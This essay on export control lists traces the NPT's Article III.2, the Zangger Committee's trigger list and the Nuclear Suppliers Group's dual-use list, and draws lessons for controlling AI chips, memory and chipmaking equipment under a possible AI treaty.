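# From nuclear trigger lists to lists of AI chips and chipmaking equipment

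## What a treaty list does and what an AI list would cover

A control list is a catalogue of goods, materials and technology whose export a government restricts. Treaties that touch on trade tend to need one because diplomats agree on general words, and a customs officer or exporter then has to decide whether a particular shipment falls under them. Nuclear suppliers have kept shared lists for this purpose since the 1970s. Governments also keep lists of computers, chips and the machines that make chips. A treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would need a list too if it limited AI partly by controlling the hardware that AI runs on, as several published drafts do.

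### Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear lists go back to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), in force since 1970, and in particular to its Article III.2. Under that article, a party may supply two kinds of goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful use only if the nuclear material involved is "subject to the safeguards required by this Article". One is "source or special fissionable material" itself. The other is equipment and other material that is "especially designed or prepared" for making, processing or using special fissionable material.

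Source material is natural or depleted uranium, or thorium. Special fissionable material is plutonium-239, uranium-233 or enriched uranium, and a state can make a bomb from it if it is pure enough. A laboratory can identify either kind of material from a sample, but it cannot as easily determine whether a pump or a pressure vessel is "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work, and the treaty does not define the phrase.

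The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The US Department of Energy's *The Safeguards System of the International Atomic Energy Agency* gives the first explosions by the five states that qualify as 1945 for the United States, 1949 for the Soviet Union (whose seat Russia now holds), 1952 for Britain, 1960 for France and 1964 for China. Every other state is a non-nuclear-weapon state, including India, which first tested a device in 1974 and never joined the treaty. A country can therefore own nuclear weapons and still be a buyer to whom the condition in Article III.2 applies.

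Safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency's brochure *IAEA Safeguards* (2024) compares the core of this work to a bank audit. Inspectors check a plant's records against the state's reports, then confirm that the material is there. They count and weigh items, take samples for analysis, swipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work, and leave seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. In 2023 the agency had about 26,000 seals in place, maintained 1,376 cameras and carried out 3,136 verifications in the field.

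Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. States outside the treaty have no such duty. Article III.2 therefore matters most for sales to them, where the seller's condition may be the only reason the buyer admits inspectors.

### Bans, licences and conditions of supply

Listing an item has no effect until a rule attaches consequences to it, and those consequences vary a good deal in severity.

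The simplest rule a treaty can apply to a listed item is a ban. Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", and no inspection or certificate makes such a transfer lawful.

Most trade controls work through licences instead. An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item abroad. In Britain, according to the government's guidance *UK strategic export controls*, exporters must check for themselves whether their goods are on the consolidated control list and apply for a licence well before shipping. Exporting a listed item without one is a crime. Licences are harder to get for some items and destinations than for others. For less sensitive trade, Britain has offered open general licences. According to the older, since withdrawn guide *Do I need an export licence?*, the government publishes these in advance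 with fixed terms, and a company only has to register and follow them. At the other extreme, officials apply a presumption of denial, which means they refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them to grant it.

The United States moved some AI chips along this scale in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control office, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going from the United States to China and Macau. The rule covered chips up to about the level of the H200, a data-centre chip from the American designer Nvidia. These chips stayed on the list and still needed a licence, but the rule added conditions. For instance, an applicant had to certify that total shipments of the product to China and Macau would not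 exceed half of what American customers had received, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples before export.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), a press release from the committee's Republican majority, reports requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000, or about a quarter. The Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*, which drew on Reuters, says the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. That period began before the January rule, so the totals do not isolate the rule's effect. They also do not count deliveries. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, a Commerce Department official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very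 few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

Under the nuclear lists, a seller may deliver a listed item once the buyer has accepted a requirement that the suppliers fixed in advance. The lists are called "trigger lists" because exporting a listed item "triggers" IAEA safeguards, in the words of the Zangger Committee (2026), the group of supplier states that wrote the original list. A single item can bring a whole reactor's fuel under inspection. Suppose a company wants to sell a coolant pump for a reactor in a country outside the NPT. The listing does not forbid the sale, but it commits the seller's government to make sure, before the pump leaves, that the uranium going into that reactor and the plutonium coming out of it will be under a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

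In practice a government enforces a condition of supply through its licensing office, by refusing the licence until the buyer has met the condition, so the two effects overlap. They differ in who holds the discretion. Case-by-case licensing leaves the decision to officials in one capital, who may decide differently next year. A shared condition of supply binds all the participating sellers alike, which keeps one of them from winning an order by asking fewer questions, and the buyer can see beforehand what it would have to accept. (It still has no guarantee that anyone will sell.)

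Nuclear safeguards track uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and seal. Computing consumes no equivalent material, so inspectors under an AI treaty would have to track the chips themselves or the work that people run on them. A condition of supply would be only as effective as those checks.

### Defining an item by purpose or by performance

A list entry can describe an item by what its maker designed it for. A child's car seat, for example, is designed to hold a child safely in a car, and a thick cushion does not become one because a child sits on it. The NPT's phrase "especially designed or prepared" describes items this way, as does "specially designed or modified for military use", the wording for military goods in *UK strategic export controls*.

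A list can instead name a measurable value. European law treats an electric bicycle as a bicycle if the motor's continuous power is at most 250 watts and the assistance cuts out by 25 kilometres an hour. A more powerful or faster machine falls under stricter vehicle rules, whatever its manufacturer intended. Control lists use such performance thresholds mainly for dual-use items, which have ordinary civilian uses but can also serve a weapons programme or another controlled purpose. A machine tool or a computer has no single purpose to test for, so the list specifies a precision or a speed.

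A purpose test keeps its meaning as technology advances, since a centrifuge for enriching uranium still meets the test if it spins twice as fast. But someone has to prove the purpose from drawings, contracts or the item's shape, and a buyer who adapts ordinary goods may evade the control. A performance test is much easier to check. The January 2026 rule limited case-by-case review to chips with a Total Processing Performance (TPP, the American measure of a chip's speed) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, both of which a laboratory can measure. But manufacturers can design chips to fall just under the limits. Thresholds can also become outdated, because a speed that only a few exceptional machines reach today may be ordinary in a few years, and the list then covers goods that nobody meant to control.

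The purpose test has a further weakness for AI. It could usefully separate chips designed for AI from chips designed for telephones, but it could not separate dangerous AI from harmless AI, because the same chip can train a model that a treaty might forbid or run a translation service.

Neither method covers an item that is not on the list. Governments partly fill this gap with end-use controls, which restrict an item because of its intended use or its user. Britain can require a licence for an unlisted item if it may be going to a programme for weapons of mass destruction. *Do I need an export licence?* gives the example of ordinary cryogenic equipment that could end up in a nuclear weapons facility.

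### The AI hardware chain

An AI list could attach to any of several stages between a chip designer's office and a working data centre.

The chain starts with companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google, which design accelerators, the processors on which developers train and run large AI models. Such a model consists mostly of very large tables of numbers, called weights, and using it means repeatedly multiplying those tables by other tables. An accelerator is well suited to this because it has thousands of simple arithmetic units that carry out the same operation in parallel, whereas a laptop's main processor has a modest number of more versatile cores. The finished design is a set of files, which can be sent abroad without passing through customs.

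A chip factory then uses the files to make the chips. For the most advanced processors, that factory usually belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. The factory starts with a wafer, a polished silicon disc about 30 centimetres across with a light-sensitive coating. A lithography tool projects a greatly shrunken image of the circuit pattern onto the coating. Other machines etch the pattern into the layer below, deposit thin films of metal or insulator, alter the silicon's electrical properties and polish the surface flat. The wafer goes through these steps dozens of times, gaining a layer each time. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools for advanced chips use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools use 13.5 nanometres. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV tools.

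High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from a separate set of factories, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. It consists of stacked memory chips with electrical connections running vertically through the stack. It holds the model's weights close to the processor and delivers them quickly, because arithmetic units sit idle without data. As a rough example, a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. To write one more word, or piece of a word, for a single user, the chip generally has to read all 70 gigabytes. At 6,500 gigabytes per second, the ceiling in the American rule, it can do so about 93 times a second, and faster arithmetic would not raise that number.

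A packaging plant mounts the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring and encloses them as one component. Before this step, the processor and its memory can be shipped as separate goods, so a list that named only finished accelerators would cover neither.

Server makers then fit the packaged accelerators, often eight to a machine, onto boards with ordinary processors, network equipment, power supplies and cooling. A data centre houses and links the servers so that tens of thousands of accelerators or more can work on one model.

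The comparison with nuclear trade is weaker here, because a company can rent computing from chips in another country, whereas plutonium has to be physically moved to its user. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) describes American rules, effective from 19 November 2026, aimed at overseas data centres that sell large amounts of computing to companies in restricted countries. The same rules require licences for advanced chips in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited by Singh, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. If that is roughly right, a list that covered only chips crossing borders would miss much of the computing it was meant to control.

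The stages also differ in how long their products stay useful. Accelerators are typically useful for a few years. A lithography tool can print chips for much longer, including designs that did not exist when it was sold, which is a reason to treat tools more strictly than the chips they make. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide what to list, how strictly to treat each item and how to word its entry. They would also have to decide who could change the list, because these choices would need revisiting as the hardware changed.

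## How the Zangger Committee turned Article III.2 into a list

The NPT created no body to decide which equipment counted as "especially designed or prepared". If each supplier government had drawn up its own list, reactor builders whose governments read the phrase strictly would have lost orders to competitors whose governments read it loosely. In 1971, 15 states that sold nuclear goods, or expected to, began meeting in Vienna. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, they wanted a common definition of the equipment and common export conditions, "on a basis of fair commercial competition". The group took the name of its chairman, the Swiss professor Claude Zangger.

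### From the Vienna meetings to INFCIRC/209

In 1972 the group reached consensus on a set of "understandings" in two memoranda. Memorandum A deals with nuclear material, and Memorandum B deals with equipment and with non-nuclear materials that reactors need.

Two more years passed before any government announced that it would follow them. Nonproarchive's *Pages 4-9 from FCO 551200* (2023), a description of British Foreign Office papers from 1973, records technical talks between American and Soviet officials on 26 and 27 February and a further meeting on 1 March. The Soviet Union, a major supplier, brought its own list of items that it thought should require safeguards, asked for clarification of some entries on the committee's list and proposed additions. It did not plan to attend the committee's meeting on 19 March, though it might meet a group of other exporters later.

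The final memoranda carry the date 14 August 1974, according to a committee history printed in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990). The members accepted them by exchanging diplomatic notes. Nobody signed a joint agreement. Each note amounted to a unilateral declaration that the government would apply the understandings through its own export law. The commitment therefore binds companies more firmly than it binds governments: an exporter who ships a listed pump without the required licence breaks the law of its own country, but a government that departs from the understandings has broken no agreement with the other members. (It may still have violated Article III.2 itself.)

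The members also wanted buyers and other states to know the terms. On 22 August 1974 the Director General of the IAEA received identical letters from eight governments. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974) names them as Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the letters, the governments said they would act in line with the memoranda and asked him to inform every member of the agency. He did so on 3 September 1974 in an information circular, INFCIRC/209. The agency only passed on the information and had neither written nor adopted the list.

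Other governments sent their own letters over the next few years, but three committee members, Belgium, Italy and Switzerland, did not. Those three later told the agency that they would follow the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a second body of exporters that first met in 1975.

### The two memoranda and the annex

Memorandum A was the easier of the two memoranda to write, because its drafters could copy the definitions of source and special fissionable material from the IAEA's Statute. Its procedures do not apply to exports below set amounts. In the current text, which the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025) reproduces as INFCIRC/209/Rev.6, those amounts for exports to one country in a calendar year are 500 kilograms of natural uranium, 1,000 kilograms of depleted uranium, 1,000 kilograms of thorium and 50 "effective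 grams" of special fissionable material.

The last of these limits is stricter for more highly enriched uranium, which is closer to what a bomb needs. In safeguards practice, an effective gram of plutonium is one gram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the number of effective grams is the weight in grams multiplied by the square of the enrichment, written as a fraction. Fifty effective grams is about 31 kilograms of uranium at 4 per cent, a common level for reactor fuel, but only about 62 grams at 90 per cent, a level high enough for a weapon.

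Memorandum B had to define "especially designed or prepared". It now has seven categories, which together cover the industrial stages that nuclear material passes through.

| Category | What the plant or material does | An item in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Sustain a chain reaction, which also turns some uranium into plutonium | Pumps for the primary coolant |
| Non-nuclear materials for reactors | Slow neutrons down so that the chain reaction continues | Graphite and heavy water |
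| Reprocessing plants | Separate plutonium and uranium from used fuel | Remotely operated machines that chop up fuel rods |
| Fuel fabrication plants | Make fuel and seal it in metal tubes | Automatic machines that weld end caps onto the tubes |
| Isotope separation plants | Enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235 | Rotor tubes for gas centrifuges |
| Heavy water plants | Concentrate deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen | Columns packed with a hydrogen-exchange catalyst |
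| Conversion plants | Change uranium or plutonium into the chemical form that the next plant needs | Systems that make uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich |

These headings would not help an exporter much without the annex, which the members describe as "clarifying" Memorandum B. The annex is far longer than the memorandum and contains most of the definitions. Its entry for centrifuge rotor tubes, for example, covers thin-walled cylinders that are especially designed or prepared for that use, have walls no more than 12 millimetres thick and a diameter between 75 and 650 millimetres, and are made of one of several very strong materials. A manufacturer can rule out thicker-walled pipes at once, but tubes that fit all the measurements are covered only if they were also especially designed or prepared as rotor tubes.

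Explanatory notes also help by pointing to evidence. The note on coolant pumps includes pumps certified to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for the most safety-critical nuclear components, or to an equivalent standard. Manufacturers don't get this certification for ordinary pumps, so an official can check for a certificate instead of working out what the designer intended.

### The three conditions of supply

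A government that wants to sell a trigger-list item must impose up to three conditions, depending on the buyer.

The first requires the buyer to promise that the nuclear material it receives, or that a plant produces, processes or uses with the help of the supplied item, will not go into "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The phrase "other nuclear explosive devices" matters because India had described its test of May 1974 as a peaceful nuclear explosion. In a further letter that October, which the IAEA circulated, the United States said it understood its own supply agreements to rule out use in any nuclear explosive device.

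The second condition, which gives the trigger list its name, is IAEA safeguards on that nuclear material. If the export is uranium or plutonium, a safeguards agreement must cover it as soon as the buyer's state takes responsibility for it, and no later than when it arrives.

Both conditions apply only to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT, which today chiefly means India, Israel and Pakistan. The memoranda require much less of them than the NPT requires of its non-nuclear-weapon members, because the safeguards cover only the supplied item and the material connected with it. A buyer can run an uninspected home-built reactor next to an inspected imported one. The NPT's 1995 review conference called for safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities as a precondition for new supply, a policy known as full-scope safeguards. In October 2000 the committee was still discussing whether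 to adopt that policy, according to a State Department fact sheet. The 2025 text of the memoranda keeps the narrower condition.

The third condition covers re-export. Under Memorandum B, a government exporting listed equipment to anyone, including another NPT member, must obtain assurances that the buyer will not re-export it to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty unless that state accepts safeguards. Without this condition, a seller could avoid the safeguards requirement by sending a centrifuge component through a friendly country that did not impose it.

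The resale rule in Memorandum A is narrower, requiring the assurance only when material goes to "a nuclear-weapon State not party to the NPT". That made sense in 1974, when France and China were both outside the treaty and had no duty under it to ask their own customers for safeguards. Both joined in 1992, so on a literal reading the rule now applies to no country. Every revision has kept the clause, but the Zangger Committee states the condition without that restriction in its 2026 paper, which suggests that members do not rely on the literal wording.

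### Graphite and heavy water

Reactor materials needed a different kind of entry from pumps and tubes. A block of graphite has no moving parts or special shape to show an inspector its purpose, and furnace makers also buy very pure graphite. The current entries therefore cover a material only if it meets all three tests of physical property, quantity and intended use.

Graphite can serve as a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. It must be pure, because boron and some other impurities absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. The entry covers graphite with a purity better than 5 parts per million "boron equivalent" and a density above 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre.

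Boron equivalent is a way of adding up different impurities according to the harm they do. For an impurity Z, the annex gives

boron equivalent of Z = concentration of Z × (σ_Z × A_B) / (σ_B × A_Z)

where σ is how readily an element captures slow neutrons and A is its atomic mass, and the subscript B stands for boron. A laboratory works this out for each impurity and adds the results. With standard values for the constants, one part per million of cadmium counts as about 0.32 parts of boron, whereas one part per million of iron counts as about 0.00065. Suppose that a sample contains 2 parts per million of boron, 3 of cadmium and 1,000 of iron. Its total is roughly 2 + 0.95 + 0.65, or 3.6, so it meets the purity test despite all the iron. A simple limit on total impurities would have let it through as dirty graphite. The formula measures the property that a reactor designer cares about, and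 it still works if a supplier changes the mix of impurities.

The graphite entry applies only to quantities above 1 kilogram. A graphite reactor can hold hundreds of tonnes or more, so this limit exempts only laboratory samples. Whether larger quantities are covered depends mostly on the third test, which is whether the graphite is for use in a nuclear reactor. The IAEA text of 1990 instead had an allowance of 30 tonnes per country in any 12 months and did not mention use.

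Heavy water is water in which deuterium has replaced ordinary hydrogen. It is such a good moderator that a reactor using it can run on natural uranium instead of enriched fuel. The entry covers deuterium, heavy water and any other deuterium compound with more than one deuterium atom for every 5,000 hydrogen atoms. It applies if the material is for use in a reactor and one country receives more than 200 kilograms of deuterium atoms in a calendar year.

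The ratio is low, since ordinary water already has about one deuterium atom for every 6,400 of hydrogen. But the quantity test counts deuterium atoms, which keeps the entry from covering a great deal of harmless water and means that a seller gains nothing by diluting the product. Two hundred kilograms of deuterium is the amount in about one tonne of pure heavy water, or in nearly 4,500 tonnes of water at the 1:5,000 ratio.

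Because the limit applies to each calendar year, a supplier could send 200 kilograms on 31 December and another 200 on 1 January without exceeding either year's limit. The 1990 wording, "any period of 12 months", did not allow this, but a calendar year is simpler for a licensing office to administer.

A note above both entries makes the seller's government responsible for deciding whether an export is for reactor use. If the government decides it is not, the section does not cover the material, however pure it is. The re-export condition does not apply either, so a furnace company that bought the graphite honestly could resell it without having given any assurance under the trigger list. A use test spares ordinary trade much paperwork, but it depends heavily on what the buyer declares and how well the licensing office checks the declaration.

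### What "especially designed or prepared" settles and leaves open

For equipment, the treaty's phrase "especially designed or prepared" refers to the item's design. A pump designed for reactor coolant is on the list even if the buyer means to keep it in a warehouse as a spare. Conversely, use in a heavy water plant is not enough to put an item on the list. In November 2025 the committee deleted the annex's entry for infrared absorption analysers on the ground that the ones used in heavy water plants are not especially designed or prepared for making heavy water.

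This gives honest manufacturers some certainty, since they usually know why they designed a product. It also lets the drafters separate similar devices by their role. For example, the reprocessing section covers neutron measurement systems built to work with a plant's automatic process controls, but excludes neutron instruments designed for nuclear material accounting, which safeguards inspectors need.

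Neither memorandum defines the phrase in general terms, however, so governments could reasonably disagree about whether to list a product with two intended uses, such as a pump designed for both reactors and chemical plants. Components raise the same difficulty. The annex notes that some stationary parts of a gas centrifuge are easy to make from common materials, although they are specially designed, but that a centrifuge plant needs so many of them that "quantities can provide an important indication of end use". An order for five thousand such parts is therefore much stronger evidence of a centrifuge plant than an order for five.

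The phrase is even harder to apply to isotope separation. Hospitals and laboratories use stable isotopes (non-radioactive varieties of elements), and the machines that separate them can closely resemble machines that enrich uranium. A firm could truthfully say that it had designed its centrifuge for medical work. The members therefore applied the isotope section to gas centrifuges, gaseous diffusion, plasma separation and aerodynamic equipment, whether the customer wants uranium or stable isotopes. For laser and chemical methods, where more depends on the element, governments decide case by case. The extension leaves out electromagnetic equipment. In effect, equipment in the first group is now controlled for what it could do rather than for its purpose. The text calls these controls "complementary" to the controls on especially designed equipment, and so does not claim that the treaty's phrase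 already covered them.

The phrase "especially designed or prepared" gives the least protection when a buyer puts ordinary goods to nuclear use. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) reconstructs one such case from British archives. By 1976 British officials knew that Pakistan might be seeking inverters for uranium enrichment. Many factories and lifts use inverters, which supply electric current at a chosen frequency. Centrifuge motors need an unusually high frequency, but a high-frequency inverter built for another industry was not especially designed for nuclear use, so the trigger list did not stop the sale. Britain had to use its own export law and ask other manufacturing countries, one at a time, to do the same.

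The annex later added inverters, under the name "frequency changers". The 1990 version listed an output of 600 to 2,000 hertz, frequency control better than 0.1 per cent, distortion below 2 per cent and efficiency above 80 per cent. But it still covered only devices especially designed or prepared to supply centrifuge motors. A general-purpose inverter that met all four figures would have remained outside the entry, and a careful buyer would have ordered that kind of product. Closing that gap required controls on dual-use goods, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted in 1992.

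Each exporting government decides these questions for itself. In their 2025 letter to the IAEA, the members reserved the right to interpret and implement the procedures at their own discretion and to control items that are not on the list. A company or a buyer cannot appeal to the committee, and two members may classify the same pump differently. The Zangger Committee also describes the listed items as "illustrative examples" of equipment within its understandings, so an item's absence from the list does not prove that Article III.2 permits its export without safeguards.

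### An informal committee for a binding treaty

Governments gave an informal committee the job of interpreting a binding treaty. The committee's published histories record that it chose to be informal but don't explain why, though the circumstances suggest some reasons. Several of the original 15 members had not yet joined the NPT and could hardly have acted as an official organ of it. The treaty gave nobody the authority to issue binding interpretations, and an amendment would have needed the approval of a majority of all its parties, including every nuclear-weapon state among them. A government could make a unilateral declaration as soon as it was ready.

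The arrangement made it easier to bring in suppliers that distrusted one another. The Soviet Union planned to miss the committee's March 1973 meeting, but 17 months later it sent its letter on the same day as the United States. China wrote to the agency about its nuclear export procedures in 1997. The State Department fact sheet from International Information Programs credits the committee's relative informality with letting it lead on issues that would have been harder to resolve in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Members also exchange yearly reports on their exports and licences to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT, which should help them notice if one undercuts the rest. Both the reports and the meetings are confidential, according to NTI's *Zangger Committee ZAC*. Confidentiality probably makes it easier for firms to disclose sales, but it also keeps outsiders from seeing how consistently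 members apply the list.

Because the committee worked by consensus, any member could block an entry, and Stewart reports that the early list had a reputation as a "lowest common denominator". Members could also refuse to treat an agreed entry as part of the treaty. When the committee aligned its list with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's in November 1977, it added plants for making heavy water. Belgium, Italy and Switzerland objected that these plants were outside the scope of Article III.2 and that listing them would implicitly change the treaty.

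They had a point. A heavy water plant contains no uranium or plutonium. It makes a material that goes into a reactor, and only the reactor produces plutonium. But heavy water was itself on the list, and it would be strange to control heavy water while freely selling the plants that make it. The three governments avoided the argument by controlling the plants under their commitments to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The same dispute could arise over chipmaking tools. If an AI treaty restricted only accelerators, and a technical committee later added the lithography tools that make them, a reluctant supplier could object that the tools are one step removed from what the treaty restricts. The treaty's drafters could prevent this by naming production equipment in the articles and leaving only the details to the list.

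France, a major exporter, stayed out of the committee because of its link to the NPT, which France considered discriminatory and refused to join. Charles Van Doren, an American official, told the British in the 1970s that it might have been wiser to draft the committee's conclusions in broader terms, without tying them to the treaty. France joined the NPT in August 1992, and the IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974), an index of the circulars, lists an October 1992 letter from France about nuclear exports.

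The list's link to the treaty also gave it a legitimacy that a private agreement among sellers would have lacked. Conferences of all the NPT's parties have repeatedly acknowledged the committee's work, though often without naming it. The 1975 conference noted that suppliers had adopted minimum safeguards requirements, and the 2000 conference recommended regular reviews of the list. Fritz Schmidt, who chaired the committee from 1993 to 2005, relied on such declarations. His *Closing the Gaps* (2005) argued that parties should look beyond the letter of the treaty, because review conferences exist partly to interpret it. This argument is weaker for later years, since the conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document. Acknowledgment by a conference also does not make the list binding on the roughly 150 parties that never joined the committee.

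In 1981 British officials took a proposal for controls on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee rather than to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had not held a full meeting since 1977. According to Stewart, they argued that the committee had more members, drew its authority from formal NPT commitments and was less open to the charge, common among developing countries, that nuclear "haves" were acting against the "have-nots". But the committee's mandate was to interpret "especially designed or prepared", so it could not simply list ordinary industrial goods, and the measures it adopted were limited in scope.

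## How the Nuclear Suppliers Group added technology and dual-use goods

India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974, three months before the Zangger Committee's memoranda took their final form. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards, partly because, as Stewart notes, the two countries agreed on the transfer before the IAEA existed. The United States had provided heavy water. In June Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" as well. His remark appears in *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), government papers that the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute, published with commentary.

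Kissinger's advisers wanted the main suppliers to agree on stricter terms, and they did not think the Zangger Committee could deliver them.

### Why the suppliers needed France

One problem was that the committee's list, like Article III.2, covered equipment and material but not technology. A company could sell the plans and training for an enrichment plant without triggering safeguards. The other problem was France, a big exporter outside both the treaty and the committee. In March 1974, before the Indian test, a subcommittee of the National Security Council had warned that suppliers might abandon the committee's list if they feared that France would undercut them by selling the same items without safeguards.

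Kissinger chose a small, quiet meeting over a large public conference. He needed France there, because West Germany would come only if the other key suppliers did, and Japan was unlikely to come without France. French diplomats worried that other countries would see the group as a "cartel" of nuclear haves. In April 1975 Kissinger gave them the three assurances they had asked for: the group would decide by consensus, its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and its meetings would be confidential. Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany then met in London. The "London Club" later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, or NSG.

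Each of those assurances had a drawback. French officials predicted that a group working by consensus would produce "the least common denominator", and George Vest, one of the American negotiators, agreed that this was "the nature of such activities". Because old contracts were protected, the group's decisions did not apply to a French deal to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant. France gave up that deal only in 1977, after separate talks with the United States. Confidentiality made it easier to believe the charge that the group was a secret cartel. The members settled their guidelines in November 1975 but kept them secret for more than two years. They published them through the IAEA in February 1978, as INFCIRC/254, partly to answer that charge.

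### What the guidelines added

The group adopted the Zangger list and attached a longer set of conditions to it. Unlike the Zangger Committee's safeguards conditions, the group's guidelines cover exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it has joined the treaty. According to Stewart, France asked the others to confirm this because it wanted the guidelines to be non-discriminatory. Countries that had joined the treaty and accepted inspectors therefore now faced terms that the treaty did not contain.

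The group also added technology to the list, including the know-how for running a gas centrifuge plant. Conditions of supply are hard to apply to technology because inspectors cannot put a seal on what an engineer has learned, as they can on a pump. The guidelines therefore required safeguards on any enrichment or reprocessing plant that a buyer built itself using transferred technology, and the seller had to get the buyer's promise of this before handing over the drawings. Chip designs raise a similar difficulty because they are files, but a factory that makes chips from them is at least as visible as an enrichment plant.

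The guidelines called for "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, but did not ban such sales. These plants can also make material for bombs, and a state that expelled its inspectors would still have the plant. A buyer of an enrichment plant had to agree not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the seller's consent. The guidelines also encouraged sellers to help run sensitive plants. The United States had wanted to make this compulsory, but other members objected strongly. Sellers were left to judge for themselves how much restraint was enough. The group tried again in the early 1990s to agree on something firmer but failed, and the subject stayed on its agenda for most of the next two decades.

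The guidelines also required buyers to protect nuclear material and plants against theft, and to pass on the same conditions if they resold what they had bought.

The members could not agree to require full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear activities. Canada pressed hardest for them in 1975. France replied that this was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", which it had refused for itself. Britain tried to get around the objection with an idea called "contamination", under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. For example, a home-built reprocessing plant would have to admit inspectors if it ever took in fuel from an imported reactor. But a government could have avoided this by keeping its imported and home-made material apart, and the scheme did not settle the argument. When President Carter's administration revived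 the proposal for full-scope safeguards in 1977, France and West Germany were still opposed. The group held a full meeting that September and did not hold another until March 1991.

By then France was preparing to join the NPT, which removed its reason for objecting. In Warsaw in April 1992, the members made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new exports of trigger-list items to non-nuclear-weapon states. A buyer could no longer keep a reactor closed to inspectors and still import these items. The rule had exceptions for safety and for existing contracts. By 1994 other members were complaining about Russia's plans to supply India with enriched uranium and a power plant.

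### Khan, Iraq and the goods that nobody had listed

Full-scope safeguards would not have stopped the two best-known buyers of the period, because both relied heavily on goods not on the list.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of URENCO, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He gave Pakistan URENCO's centrifuge designs in 1974 and returned in 1975 to run the country's enrichment programme. By 1977 he was buying through contacts among URENCO's European suppliers, and most of what he sought was dual-use. British officials called such goods "grey area" items. They could not treat every order as suspect without badly hurting British exporters, but some goods would end up in a weapons programme if they accepted every reasonable explanation.

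Stewart traces Britain's effort to control exports of inverters, which it had begun to worry about in 1976. In October 1978 the Department of Trade still had "misgivings" about the effect on ordinary trade, and accepted an export control only because nothing else seemed workable. Britain then approached five countries that it believed made suitable inverters, and planned to approach six more that might. It left out a third group of possible makers, which included the Soviet Union, partly because it did not want Moscow to exploit the issue politically. It did not go through the NSG, which had stopped meeting, and France preferred informal contacts anyway. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. A control that takes two years to agree in one country, and longer in others, is too slow to stop a buyer who can place the next order within weeks.

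Iraq was a harder case for the existing system because it belonged to the NPT and had already accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a weapons programme that Iraq had hidden from them. The 2022 edition of the group's own history, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), describes, without naming Iraq, how an NPT member bought dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and used them to build items on the trigger list.

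The "especially designed or prepared" test could not have covered those purchases, because a state can make its own centrifuge parts on a lathe designed for the car industry. Requiring Iraq to accept safeguards as a condition of the sale would have achieved nothing either, because Iraq had accepted them years before and did not declare the secret work.

Carlton Thorne, who chaired the group's working party on dual-use goods, later said that members had known of the problem since the 1970s and that Iraq had not suddenly revealed it. He thought the war created the political support for a quick agreement, which fits the British record on Pakistan. The working party met four times in nine months and had finished its main work by early 1992. For some fifteen years before that, nobody had been able to get such a list started.

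### A separate list with measurable limits

The members kept the new list separate from the trigger list, with its own guidelines, as Part 2 of INFCIRC/254. The new list had about 65 items and took effect on 1 January 1993, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from VERTIC, a London treaty verification organisation. The list covers industrial machinery, special metals, measuring instruments and parts for explosive devices, among other items. It also covers inverters, this time whether or not they were designed for centrifuges.

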